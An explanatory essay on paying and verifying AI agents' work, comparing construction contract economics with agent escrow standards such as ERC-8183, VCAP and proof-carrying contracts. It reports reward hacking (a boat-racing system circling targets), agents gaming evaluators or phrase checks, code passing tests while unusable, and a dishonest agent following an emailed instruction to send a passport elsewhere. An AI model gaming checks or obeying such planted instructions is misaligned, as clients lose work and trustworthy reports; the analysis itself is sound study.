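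The result is this extreme because the model assumes that the builder finds an hour of attention equally burdensome whichever task it goes to. In the more general version, the best bonus for a measured task shrinks as the competing tasks become harder to measure. If doing one task makes the other easier, a bonus can help both. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a more mundane explanation for the missing clauses, which is that homeowners change their plans so often that any deadline would have to be reset.

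Evidence from how firms pay people partly supports them. In the electronics industry, the difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a firm used its own sales staff or independent representatives. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90 percent of their sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. A franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value, which is a reason to look after parts of the business that don't show up in this month's sales. An operator that moves a company's billing records and then leaves has no similar stake in the company's future.

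One remedy is to split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a client should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, tie that worker's pay closely to results, and give the rest to someone else whose pay depends less on results. The billing company could pay an operator by milestone to copy the records and pay a person by the hour to read the old contracts.

A flat payment, though, depends on the provider doing decent work without a bonus. An employee or a builder who takes some pride in the job may do that, but an AI agent's operator whom the client can't identify could take the fee and deliver nothing.

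Saving money can damage quality too. Suppose the operator on the database move could save $400 by switching to a cheaper AI model. That model passes all the agreed tests but adds a 5 percent chance of a hidden billing error that would cost the company $20,000. The operator keeps the $400, and the switch costs the company $1,000 on average.

In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) model public services whose quality a contract can't fully specify, and apply the model to private prisons. In their model, a private contractor keeps more of the benefit from its own ideas than a government employee does, so it tries harder both to improve the service and to cut costs. It usually cuts costs too far because it ignores the damage to any quality that the contract can't cover. In *Private Operation with Public Supervision*, Cabral, Lazzarini and Azevedo argue for a compromise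 in which private firms run prisons under state-appointed supervisors.

This result matters most when the provider can easily make cuts that the client would neither notice nor be able to prove. AI work seems to fit that description. A client can watch a builder pour thinner concrete, but it may never learn which AI model did its work or how many checks the operator skipped. The contract could name the model and require logs, but those terms only cover the cuts the client thought of.

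### When the job changes halfway

Tying a fee to acceptance criteria also assumes that the client asked for the right thing, and building clients often find out that they didn't. *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2003) lists the usual reasons: the plans are defective, the client wants something different, or the ground isn't what the survey suggested.

A provider working for a fixed price won't do extra work for free, so the two sides negotiate a change order, a written amendment that sets out the new work and any change in price or time. The client, provider and architect all sign it. The provider may blame the plans while the client blames the workmanship. The client also can't easily get another quote, because the provider is already on site. If they can't agree, the architect can often order the change anyway and set a price based on the reasonable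 cost of the work plus an allowance for overhead and profit.

The main alternative is a cost-plus contract, in which the client reimburses what the provider spends and adds a fee. Because the provider gets its money back whatever the client asks for, the two argue less over changes, but the provider has little reason to keep costs down.

Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, model the choice between the two. In a simplified version, a fixed price is better if

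s > q × h

where s is what the provider saves by having to watch its own costs, q is the chance that the plans will need changing, and h is the extra loss from renegotiating under a fixed price. If s is $1,000 and h is $4,000, the client should choose a fixed price only when the chance of a change is below one in four.

The client can reduce q by writing more detailed plans, but that gets more expensive as the job gets more complicated. Simple jobs therefore tend to suit detailed plans and a fixed price, while complicated jobs tend to suit less detailed plans and a cost-plus contract.

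Private clients seem to behave roughly this way. Between 1995 and 2000, they negotiated 44 percent of their non-residential building projects in Northern California with a chosen contractor, which usually leads to a cost-plus contract, and put only 18 percent out to open competitive bidding. They were more likely to negotiate complicated projects, and negotiated work tended to go to larger, more experienced firms. Public bodies, whose rules strongly favour bidding, used open bidding for 97 percent of their projects. Complicated projects also differ from simple ones in other ways, which may partly explain the pattern among private clients.

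Payment on verified completion is a fixed-price arrangement, whereas under a cost-plus contract the client also pays for failed attempts. Escrow with fixed criteria should therefore suit the database move if both databases are well documented, but suit it poorly if the instruction is to "make billing easier for customers". If the client reimburses the operator's costs instead, computing bills are easy to record, but the client can't easily tell whether the operator needed to run the agent forty times.

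Bajari and Tadelis (2000), in *Incentive versus Transaction Costs*, an earlier version of the paper, go further and conclude that clients do better to make more complex products themselves. This is fairly easy to arrange with AI agents. The billing company could rent a model directly and have its own database staff supervise it. It could then change its mind without negotiating with anyone, but it would also bear the whole cost of failure.

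### What changes cost on California's highways

Contract changes cost money even when the two sides eventually agree. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014) estimates these costs for highway paving contracts in California. It separates the direct cost of extra work, such as more asphalt, from "adaptation costs", the costs of the disruption, haggling and disputes that come with changing a contract. Adaptation costs were an estimated 7.5 to 14 percent of the winning bid, much more than the profit margins firms gained from private information or a lack of competitors, which auction economists had mostly focused on.

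*Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, an earlier draft by Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2007), explains how bids can reveal unrecorded costs. Experienced contractors can often see from the plans that changes are coming. If they expect a dollar of extra profit from those changes, competition should push their bids down by a dollar. But for some kinds of change, in the draft's estimates, bids rose by about two dollars for each dollar of expected extra payment. Contractors apparently expected the changes to cost them more than the state would pay and added the difference to their bids, so the incomplete plans raised the state's price before work began.

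These estimates depend on a model of how firms bid, but several methods in the draft led to similar conclusions. At the same rate, changes on the $10,000 billing job would cost $750 to $1,400 on top of the extra work. The true figure could be lower because an agent has no crews or trucks to reschedule, which should make disruption cheaper. But people would spend just as long arguing about whether a new discount type was part of the original job, and the figure could be higher because custom software probably changes more than road surfacing does.

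Bidders can also profit from incomplete plans by noticing a mistake and keeping quiet. California asks contractors for a price per unit of each item, multiplies these prices by its engineers' estimated quantities, and normally chooses the lowest total. The 2007 draft gives an example with 25,000 tons of asphalt at $25 per ton and 10,000 square yards of sidewalk at $9 per square yard. A contractor who expects the job to need 5,000 more tons of asphalt and 3,000 fewer square yards of sidewalk can bid $26.60 and $5 instead. Its total bid stays the same, but it collects $20,000 more if the forecast is right.

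The study found that such skewing added fairly little to costs, probably in part because the state can reject lopsided bids and renegotiate prices when quantities differ greatly from the estimates. An operator that could tell the old records were a mess could skew its bid in a similar way, quoting a low price for the main database move and a high one for each extra trial run. A client without an engineer's estimate would find this hard to notice.

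### Reputation in place of a specification

Custom software is probably the closest human precedent for agent work. Banerjee and Duflo (2000), in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, collected data on 230 custom software projects by 125 Indian firms. *Firms and Contracts Lecture 1* (Olken 2008), a set of notes for an MIT course, explains that these firms and their clients could not know how difficult a program would be until work began, and that when it ran late, each side could plausibly blame the other.

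A fixed price makes the software firm pay for overruns, but it also gives the client a reason to behave badly, for example by insisting that a new feature was part of the original order. Under a time-and-materials contract, where the client pays for hours worked and expenses, the client bears the overrun and has to trust that the hours were necessary. Banerjee and Duflo's model therefore predicts that time-and-materials contracts will be more common where trust is greater, such as when the two firms have worked together before, when one is the other's parent company, or when the software firm is older, since firms that treat clients badly tend not to last.

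The evidence broadly supported the view that reputation matters. Both the contracts firms signed and the outcomes after renegotiation varied with characteristics that plausibly reflect reputation. The variation in outcomes is important for anyone designing an escrow program because it means the original contract didn't settle who finally paid. The study is a survey rather than an experiment, so trusted firms may also have been getting different kinds of work.

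A simple model in Olken's notes, based on work by the economist Jean Tirole, shows how repeat business can replace a test. The client can see whether it received good work but couldn't prove it in court. Suppose the billing company orders a discount review every month, and after each one there is a probability λ that the relationship ends for unrelated reasons. An operator that fakes a report keeps that month's fee, p, and never gets another order. One that works honestly earns p − c for an average of 1/λ months. Honesty pays if

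(p − c)/λ ≥ p, or p(1 − λ) ≥ c

If c is $300 and there is a one-in-five chance that the client and agent stop working together after each job, a fee of $375 is enough. If the chance is nine in ten, the fee must be $3,000, the same as with the evaluator who passes 80 percent of poor reports. The prospect of repeat work doesn't help a client that expects to buy only once, unless other clients hear about what happened.

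If some suppliers always cheat, the client can pay new suppliers nothing for their first job, so that cheats gain nothing and honest firms accept a loss that later fees repay. This would partly solve the problem of operators that reopen under another name, because each new name would have to start unpaid. It would also be hard on honest newcomers, and a client who already has a reliable supplier might refuse a new one even for free.

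Software contracts can combine hourly and fixed-price payment. *Ex post adaptations and hybrid contracts in software development services* (Fink, Lichtenstein and Wyss, 2013) argues that highly changeable specifications lead clients and vendors to use several variations on the two. For the billing job, the company might pay by the hour for the field map, since nobody yet knows what the old database contains, and agree a fixed price for the live move once the map is finished. That seems more sensible than putting the whole $10,000 in escrow on the first day against criteria that may turn out to be wrong once the field map is done.

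### The reward inside the agent

The operator cares about its fee and keeping customers, so it has to get the agent to do what the client wants. Its instructions to the agent may also be incomplete.

Developers train some AI systems with a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that a reward function is an incomplete contract. Designers leave things out for many of the same reasons clients do. They can't foresee every situation, working out the details is expensive, and they may not know how to measure what they care about. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to race. The system scored highly by circling the same targets and never finishing.

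Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. If a vase is later put in its path and its reward counts only boxes, the robot knocks the vase over. A human mover paid by the box would walk around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Courts and customs supply terms the parties never wrote down. The New York judges did this in the case about the wrong brand of pipe, when they decided which departures from the contract were serious enough to stop payment.

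They conclude that AI systems will need to predict what the people around them would treat as wrong, and count that against an action. They don't propose giving a system a fixed list of values, because whether it's acceptable to break the vase depends on the circumstances. It may be fine if the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, for example.

Payment on inspection is worrying when an operator chooses or trains its agents by whether their work passes. The acceptance criteria then become the agents' reward, so the agents aren't rewarded for anything the client forgot to specify. The more business the operator does through one evaluator, the better its agents may get at satisfying that evaluator in ways the client would object to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on Holmstrom and Milgrom to argue that a designer may need to weaken or leave out a reward for something easy to measure to protect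 something harder to measure.

They also suggest rewarding a system for wider results. The reward for a program that tags photographs on a social network, for instance, could depend partly on the network's advertising revenue and bad publicity. The billing company could similarly make part of the fee depend on a year without billing complaints. This would catch some errors that a one-month test misses, but the operator could lose that part of the fee over complaints it didn't cause. The company would also hold the money for a year, with the same temptations that retention creates in construction.

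The comparison with contracts has limits, some of which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out. An AI system doesn't bargain over its reward, so the parts of contract theory about people hiding information to get better terms apply less clearly. They also think that outside penalties, such as damages or lost business, would be hard to apply to an AI. Their remedy is a conjecture that they didn't test. Many current agents take instructions in ordinary language and can often guess that a client wants the vase left standing, which the box-carrying robot had no way to do.

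When an agent guesses wrong, only its operator can lose money. Collateral improves the work only if the operator can respond, for example by switching models, paying a person to check more of the output or refusing jobs its agent does badly. An operator that rents somebody else's model may be unable to retrain it, even if the operator stands to lose a lot of money.

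## How do payment systems for AI agents decide that a job is done?

A builder who thinks a certificate is wrong can go to an adjudicator or a court. An AI agent's operator often can't, because the operator may not know who the client is, and a claim for a few hundred dollars would cost more than it could recover. Several designers therefore want a program to hold the fee and pay it out automatically. The program can't judge whether the job is done, so its designers have to settle in advance whose decision it acts on and what it does if no decision comes.

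### A job under ERC-8183

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, February 2026) is a draft standard for doing this on Ethereum, a public blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers maintain together). An ERC, or Ethereum Request for Comments, describes how programs on Ethereum should behave so that different firms' software can work together. In ERC-8183, the client, the provider and the evaluator each have an account, and a program releases the money only when the right account gives the right instruction.

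| State of the job | Where the money is | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Open | With the client | The client can pay in the fee or cancel |
| Funded | In escrow | The provider can submit work; the evaluator can reject the job, which refunds the client |
| Submitted | In escrow | The evaluator can approve, which pays the provider, or reject, which refunds the client |
| Completed | With the provider, minus any fees | Nobody |
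| Rejected or expired | With the client | Nobody |

The client also sets a deadline. Once it has passed, a funded or submitted job can expire, and the client gets the money back.

Each job has one price and one payment, so the company with the billing records would need four jobs of $2,500 to keep its four milestones. For the third job, moving the live records, the company describes the work it wants, names an evaluator and sets a deadline of 30 June. The operator proposes $2,500, and the company pays that into escrow on 1 June. The agent finishes on 20 June, and the operator submits a fingerprint of the results. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file. The program stores the fingerprint but never receives the records. If the evaluator approves and its fee is 2 percent, the evaluator receives $50 and the operator $2,450.

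Crapis and colleagues point out that the client can't withdraw the money on its own once the job is funded, which protects a provider who has started work. But the standard lets the client name itself as evaluator. The company could then reject the job at any time, even before delivery, and take back the full $2,500. In construction, a client who cancels halfway without good reason normally has to pay for the work already done.

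An operator should also check whether the client has attached a hook, an optional extra program that runs before and after most steps and can block them. A client could use a hook to block approval until the deadline and then collect the refund, which hooks can't block. In the sample code published with the standard, an administrator has to approve each hook first, which makes this harder.

### All or nothing

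Suppose the agent moves 20,000 customer records correctly but gets 40 discounts wrong, and correcting them would cost $150. Under the rule from the New York pipe case, the company would deduct $150 and pay $2,350. An ERC-8183 evaluator can only pay the full $2,500 for flawed work or refund all of it, and after a refund the company would still have the moved records.

The operator could correct the discounts while the evaluator waits, but it can't resubmit the job, and the corrected file would no longer match its fingerprint. One participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion on Ethereum Magicians, a forum for such proposals, defended allowing only one submission. They argued that a provider can get feedback and revise its work before submitting, so submission should mean that it has done its best. A developer of Alkahest, a rival escrow system, replied that a general standard shouldn't force this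 rule on everybody. The objection seems right for work like the discount review, because a provider who shows a draft to get feedback has given away most of the value, and the evaluator can still reject the job before the provider submits anything.

Splitting the work into four jobs limits the payment that depends on each decision to $2,500. The company has no retention, however, because the program pays the whole fee on approval. The company could imitate retention with a fifth job, worth $500, that the evaluator approves after a year without billing errors. The operator would then depend on the evaluator still being in business a year later.

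ERC-8183 also has no dispute stage. In construction, either side can challenge an interim certificate, but under this standard, rejection and expiry are final. A court could still order a client to pay, but only if the operator can find them.

Developers have proposed ways to add an appeal. One participant in the *ERC-8183* thread described AgentBond, in which three reviewers compare the input, the agent's program and the output, and two votes decide the dispute. The provider would lock up its own money, which the client would receive if the job failed. This deposit is collateral because no surety backs it, though AgentBond's term for it is "performance bond". BNB Chain, another blockchain, already offers a version of ERC-8183 that handles disputes through UMA, according to EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents*. In UMA's system, a claim stands unless somebody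 stakes money to challenge it, and holders of UMA's currency vote on challenges.

### If the evaluator never answers

Suppose the evaluator's server fails on 20 June and stays down until July. After 30 June anyone can trigger the refund, and the company gets back its $2,500 and keeps the migrated records. This is harsher on the provider than the British or American construction rules on silence. Even the American rule lets a contractor stop work, but that wouldn't help this provider, which has already finished.

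The refund makes sense if the agent has disappeared without delivering, since the client's money would otherwise be stuck forever. But the standard applies the same rule when the agent has submitted the work and the evaluator has failed to assess it. A client with some influence over the evaluator could therefore get its money back through a delay, without needing a false rejection.

The operator can also get paid after the deadline, because the refund doesn't happen until someone claims it and the approval step in the reference code doesn't check the date. If the evaluator's server comes back on 2 July and nobody has claimed the refund, the evaluator can still approve the job. Who gets the $2,500 depends on whether the approval or the refund claim reaches the blockchain first.

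Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran the escrow program on their own computers and confirmed that late approval works. They also tried 16 cases in which the provider had done the job correctly. With an ordinary evaluator, the provider was paid before the deadline in only eight. When the provider could start an automatic check itself, it was paid in all 16. They deliberately built failures into these cases, so eight in 16 isn't an estimate of how often good work goes unpaid. The jobs were also unusually easy to check, because the agent only had to compute document fingerprints, whereas no program could check the discount review that way.

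In the forum thread, the operator of Sentinel, a service that rates agents, suggested that the evaluator post its verdict to a separate program before the deadline, so that anybody could then carry it out. This would help if the evaluator went offline after reaching a decision, but not if it never looked at the work. A later deadline would help in both cases, but it would tie up the client's money for longer when an agent disappears.

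### Who pays the evaluator

The ERC-8183 specification provides only for an optional platform fee. The reference code adds an evaluator fee, which the platform's administrator sets as a percentage of the job's price. The evaluator receives this fee for approving a job but not for rejecting one.

Suppose a proper check of the live move costs the evaluator $30, and one job in four deserves rejection. If the evaluator gets a $50 fee only when it approves the work, a careful evaluator earns an average of $7.50 per job, while one that approves everything without looking earns $50. An architect's fee doesn't normally depend on whether the architect certifies the work. Paying the evaluator a flat $50 in the same way would raise the careful one's profit to $20, but the careless one would still earn $50. A flat fee therefore removes the incentive to approve bad work but gives the evaluator no incentive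 to check it. In Gujarat, the reform that improved the auditors' reports combined flat pay with repeat checks.

A percentage fee also rises with the price of the job, even when the work is no harder to check. On the $500 discount review, 2 percent would be $10, which wouldn't buy many minutes of a person's time with the old contracts. A platform can set the evaluator's fee to zero and let the client and the operator pay the evaluator separately, which would probably be wiser.

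### Signed criteria

The fee escrow in the Agentic Risk Standard, which Hua and colleagues published in April 2026, works in nearly the same way as ERC-8183. Bryan Lim of Virtuals, a platform for AI agents, co-wrote both. The main difference is that the client alone writes the job description under ERC-8183, while the Agentic Risk Standard has both sides sign an agreement before any money moves. The agreement covers the task, the fee, the acceptance criteria, how the evaluator will check them, and the deadlines. Every later instruction has to include the agreement's fingerprint, so neither side can produce a different version afterwards.

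Hua and colleagues give the example of a user named Andy, whose assistant program asks another agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The assistant offers a fee of $0.50, the agent asks for $2, and they sign at $2. The assistant locks the fee in escrow. The agent makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt, the evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement, and the escrow pays the agent or refunds Andy. (The underwriting half of the standard covers the $10 itself.)

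Signing the criteria should prevent some arguments about what the client ordered, but it won't help if the criteria leave out the discounts. The fee is again all or nothing. The agreement can set a period for disputes, but the published list of steps doesn't cover what happens if the provider contests a verdict or the evaluator never gives one, so the two sides would have to write those rules themselves.

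### A person as the fallback

Stone (2026) proposes in *VCAP* that if the automatic check fails to finish, a person should decide whether the job is done. VCAP (Verified Commerce for Agent Protocols) is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the body that standardises internet protocols. That body has not endorsed the draft, and Stone works at SwarmSync.AI.

In VCAP, a marketplace holds the fee and sends the delivered work to a verifier, which might be a program that opens web pages, an AI model, a person or some combination. The verifier returns a pass or a fail, with a log of what it did and a digital signature. If the verifier doesn't answer within a set time (30 minutes by default), the money stays in escrow and a human reviewer decides.

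Human review is fairer to the operator than an automatic refund, because the operator no longer loses the fee when a server breaks. But the draft sets no deadline for the reviewer, so the operator could wait a long time. Having a person review Andy's $2 job would also cost at least as much as the job is worth.

Some of the checks are also weak. One standard check looks for an expected phrase on a web page, so if the company asked for a page containing "all totals match", the agent could pass just by writing those words. The provider can also include a setting in its delivery message that skips the automatic check and accepts the provider's word that the job is done. A marketplace should ignore that setting unless the client has agreed to it.

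Stone recognises that a marketplace that runs its own verifier can influence who gets paid, and recommends that the client and provider choose an outside verifier together. Marketplaces must also have a procedure for contested results. But the money has already moved by the time a result is contested, and VCAP treats payments and refunds as final, so a provider who won an appeal would need the client to pay again.

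The signature in VCAP shows which verifier gave the verdict and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the verdict was right. Sun and colleagues make a similar point about ERC-8183, which could record the same approval and payment whether the work was good or bad.

### Agents that hire other agents

The operator's agent might hire a second agent to read the old contracts, as a main contractor hires an electrical firm. To check work subcontracted like this, *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), proposes that whoever orders a task should sign a certificate once it is finished. The certificate would state which agent did which task, on what date and to what specification. It would release the escrow and become part of the agent's record.

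In the billing job, the operator would check the second agent's reading of the contracts, sign a certificate for it, and send that to the company with its own work. The company would check the operator's part directly and confirm that the operator had properly verified the rest. The operator would be responsible for the second agent's work, as a main contractor is for a subcontractor's. If the second agent had misread a contract, the company would claim against the operator, which would have to recover the money from the second agent.

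A certificate can show that the operator signed it, but not that the operator opened any of the contracts before signing. To check, the company would have to repeat some of the readings itself, as the engineers did in Gujarat. This is cheaper than repeating all of them, but the company would need access to the second agent's work, and the operator may not want to reveal which supplier it uses.

Paying a second agent creates another risk for the operator. Suppose the operator pays that agent $300, and then the company's evaluator never answers. Under ERC-8183, the operator loses both its $2,500 fee and the $300. The standard allows the operator to protect itself by making the second agent's evaluator a program that approves only after the company's job has paid out. This would be a pay-when-paid clause written in code, and the second agent's payment would depend on an evaluator it had never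 dealt with.

Tomašev and colleagues would reverse the rule on silence, especially for work that is hard to judge, so that the provider gets paid if the client doesn't challenge the result within a fixed period. The provider deposits some money before it starts, and the client must match that deposit to make a challenge. A panel of human experts or AI agents decides any challenge that a program can't resolve.

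This protects the operator from a broken server, but the company has to find the 40 wrong discounts within the period. If each side has to stake $1,000, the company also has little reason to challenge over $150 of repairs. An error that appears later would damage the operator's reputation, but the operator would keep the fee. To reduce the problem, Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing work into pieces small enough to check, but they didn't test their framework.

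| | Who decides | If nobody decides in time | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8183 | The evaluator named at the start | The client can get a refund | None |
| Agentic Risk Standard, fee escrow | An evaluator, using criteria both sides signed | The agreement has to say | The agreement can set a period for disputes |
| VCAP | A verifier, usually chosen by the marketplace | The money stays in escrow until a person decides | Each marketplace sets its own procedure |
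| Tomašev and colleagues | The client or an authorised third party | The provider gets paid | A panel of people or AI agents |

### Permission and payment

AP2 and x402 are also payment protocols for agents, but neither decides whether work is good enough. AP2, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, records what a user has allowed an agent to buy. The user either approves a specific basket of goods at the time of purchase or, if they won't be present, signs a set of limits in advance. These records can settle whether the agent had permission to spend $2,500 on a database migration, but not whether the migration worked.

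With x402, a program can pay for something on the web without a person filling in a form. The program requests a file or service from a server, the server replies with a price, and the program repeats its request with a signed payment attached. The server checks the payment and provides the file or service.

With x402, either the server must work before it is paid or the client must pay before it gets the service. In two tests, Sun and colleagues interrupted x402 in its default order, and the server did the work but never got paid. When they had the client pay first, two other failures left the client without the service it had paid for. Version 2 of x402 also has an escrow option, but someone still has to decide when to release the money.

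For very small purchases, it may not be worth checking whether the job was done. A developer in the forum thread sells searches of Instagram data through x402 for less than $0.10 each and sees no need for escrow. A buyer who gets a bad answer loses a few cents and can go elsewhere. The same developer thought ERC-8183 might suit large batches, where an evaluator could count the rows and check that no fields were empty.

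### Charging per resolved case

Some sellers of AI customer-service agents charge by result without escrow. Intercom, a customer-service software company, launched its Fin agent in 2023 at $0.99 for each case it resolved. A case counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help. Zendesk, a competitor, adopted a similar charge in 2024. It waits until the conversation has gone quiet, then has an AI model judge whether the agent solved the problem. HubSpot, which sells sales and marketing software, has also been moving towards charging by result, according to AI Agent Store's *AI Agents News* (2026).

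In these arrangements, the seller defines success and counts how often the agent achieves it. Under Intercom's definition, silence can also count as success, though it is the customer's silence rather than the client's. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations. It solves 500, passes 400 to the client's staff, and in the other 100 the customer gives up in frustration. At $0.99 each, the client pays $594 for 600 resolutions, or about $1.19 for each problem the agent solved. The seller earns nothing when a customer reaches a human, so it also has a reason to make humans hard to reach.

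No client would dispute a $0.99 charge, so any argument will be about the definition or about a sample of conversations the client has read. The client's best protection is that it buys the service month after month and can stop, which is the same incentive as in the repeat-business model for the discount review. This incentive works better here than for a database move because the client sees thousands of small results before spending much.

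### How much people use agent escrow

*Where agents are being paid*, a page from ASPERN, a small data service that reads public blockchains, gave a total of 411,027 jobs between agents on Base, a blockchain connected to Ethereum, as of 8 October 2026. ASPERN's *Six risks, banded* put the total at 413,082 by 24 October, an increase of about 130 a day. The site also reports that agents have paid each other a total of $1.0 million. If that sum covers the same jobs, the average job was worth less than $2.50, and all of them together cost about as much as the one building in the first example.

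Most of these jobs probably didn't use ERC-8183. ASPERN's list of suppliers comes from Virtuals' earlier Agent Commerce Protocol, where Virtuals itself handled job acceptance, delivery checks and payment release, as Sentinel's operator explained in the forum thread. The independent evaluator that ERC-8183 introduced may have been used much less. EtherWorld reports that World Chain, like BNB Chain, has adopted the standard, but a blockchain can adopt a standard before anyone uses it for paid work.

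ASPERN counted 29,882 escrows between agents on Cardano, another blockchain, from June 2025 to late October 2026. Of these, 183 were still open. The rest had closed, which could mean either payment or a refund.

Some of the activity is testing. Sentinel pays agents to do trial jobs so that it can sell reports on how they did. Another participant in the thread described a trial of an evaluator made of three AI models, run before its developers had the standard's reference code to connect it to. Two models approved the work and one didn't, which fell just short of the required level of agreement, so the evaluator rejected the work.

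It is hard to tell how many of the remaining jobs had a real customer. Across all the agent payments that ASPERN tracks, with or without escrow, 75 percent come from 3,179 accounts that pay continuously. Those accounts could belong to businesses with regular orders or to programs that trade with each other to inflate activity. Of the 605,095 accounts that have ever paid, 58 percent did so only once, and ASPERN could match fewer than 1 percent to a named agent.

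The number of registered agents is an even worse guide. ERC-8004, a companion standard, lets anyone list an agent and rate other people's. ASPERN's count of these listings rose from about 589,000 to 1.64 million over the same 16 days, while the number of jobs on Base grew by half a percent. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined more than 170,000 listings made by mid-May on three blockchains. Only 3 to 15 percent, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description and an address where a client could reach the agent. Ratings don't help identify real jobs either. None of the 219 documents attached to ratings that Sun and colleagues were able to read contained a job number.

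People use escrow for agents' work, but mostly, it seems, for jobs worth a few dollars. A client has little to gain from cheating on a job that small, and an operator can write off the loss. Neither would be true of the $10,000 database move.

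## How reliably can an agent's finished work be checked?

Before releasing $2,500 for moving the live billing records, the company or its evaluator needs some evidence that the records are right. The table lists the five main kinds of check, starting with those that give definite results on narrow questions. Later checks come closer to measuring whether the work is good, but their results are less certain.

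| Check | What a pass establishes | A job it suits | A failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A stated condition holds in every case the proof covers | Rewriting a discount formula so that it gives the same price as the old one for every possible order | The old formula was wrong |
| Automated tests | The work gave the expected answers in the cases tried | Counting records and comparing totals after the move | A discount on the wrong account, if nobody wrote a test for it |
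| Records of steps | The agent carried out certain steps | Requesting quotes from ten named suppliers | The agent misread the quotes |
| Grading by an AI model | A model thinks the work meets a rubric, which is a list of points to score | Checking whether 1,000 customer replies are polite and complete | A fluent reply that gets the customer's contract wrong |
| Expert review | A qualified person would accept the work | Judging whether other people could maintain a new program | A rare error that the expert had no time to look for |

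### Releasing money on a proof

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system that releases escrow when an agent proves it has met the contract's goal. The proof is a mathematical argument in a formal language, and a small program can check each step. The agent has to find the proof, which may be hard, but the client can check it easily and doesn't have to trust the agent.

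The client and provider first sign a contract in this language. It sets out constraints that must hold throughout the job, a goal that releases the money once met, and a deadline. The agent then works inside a sealed system called the Airlock, which holds the escrow and is the agent's only connection to the outside world. For each action, such as booking a hotel or sending an email, the agent must submit a proof that the action respects the constraints. The Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

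In the main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa, with €300 in escrow. The agency's agent may commit at most €2,000 of the family's money, including fees. It may send the passport only to the consulate and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The goal is a confirmed booking for each night and a granted visa. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets its €300 back.

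In simplified form, the agent has to prove this before each action:

for every situation s that fits what the agent can see, and every situation s′ that the action could lead to, the constraints hold in s′

Suppose the agent has already committed €1,780 and wants to book a €210 room, and the hotel may add a fee of up to €15. The total could reach €2,005, which is over the limit, so no valid proof exists and the booking doesn't go through. With a €200 room, the total would be at most €1,995, which the agent can prove is within the limit.

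The dishonest agent in the example tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating yet, so the proof fails. The agent asks for a rating, gets a 5, asks again and gets the same 5. It then tries to send the passport to an unknown address, following an emailed instruction, and that fails too. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the commission or the suspicious email, because neither action satisfies the constraints. The agent also fails when it claims its fee while the visa is pending. Once the consulate grants the visa, the agent can prove that it has met the goal, and the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family.

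This prevents the family from holding out and keeps the agency from losing its fee when an evaluator's server is down. But the agency could do everything right and still lose the €300 because the consulate refuses the visa or takes 31 days. The agency would presumably charge more to cover that risk.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, even a hostile agent can't break the constraints, but they accept that enforcement can't repair a contract that asks for the wrong thing. The goal in their own example requires a booking for each night but doesn't require the same hotel, so an agent could move the family every day and still collect the fee.

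Another weak point is the hotel rating, which comes from an AI model that both sides choose when they sign. The contract treats the rating as true, so the proof shows only that the model gave the hotel at least a 7, and its usefulness depends on the model's judgement. The proof also assumes that the booking services behave as described. If a service confirms a room in a hotel that is already full, the agency may be able to collect its fee even though the family has no room.

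For the billing company, a proof would suit the discount formula, because there are far too many possible orders to test one by one. It would add little to the copying of 20,000 records, since a simple program can compare them all directly. It also wouldn't help much with the review of 200 unusual discounts, because someone would first have to decide what each old contract says in order to express it in formal language, and interpreting the contracts is most of the review.

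### Records that the agent did the steps

*TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes releasing escrow based on a "proof of task execution", which is a set of records and not a mathematical proof. An outside service witnesses the agent's exchanges with websites and AI models, so the agent can't invent a reply. Special hardware can also confirm which program ran.

Records like these would have exposed Testwell, the laboratory that certified concrete tests it had never run. They can also show which AI model an operator used, which would reveal a secret switch to a cheaper one. In the discount review, they could show that the agent opened all 200 contracts and sent each one to the model the company had paid for, but they couldn't show that the model understood them.

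TessPay requires stricter checks for larger payments. Below $10, it may accept a simple receipt. Between $10 and $1,000, it requires the full set of records, and above $1,000 it adds further witnesses or evidence from the hardware. The $2,500 database move would therefore get a stricter check than the $500 discount review. But the extra witnesses would only confirm again that the steps took place, and on the larger job the company mainly worries whether the results are right.

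Goenka and colleagues acknowledge that "lazy" or invented answers might pass without a way to judge quality, which they plan to add. Their later proposal, *TessIndex* (2026), would also check what an agent can do before anyone hires it.

### Code that passes its tests

Most of the evidence on automated tests comes from software. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the tests 38 percent of the time, using tests that human developers had written when they did the same tasks.

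METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's attempts and found none that the projects could have used without changes. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do its main job properly. The researchers estimated that fixing the attempts that passed would take 26 minutes on average. The human developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks from scratch.

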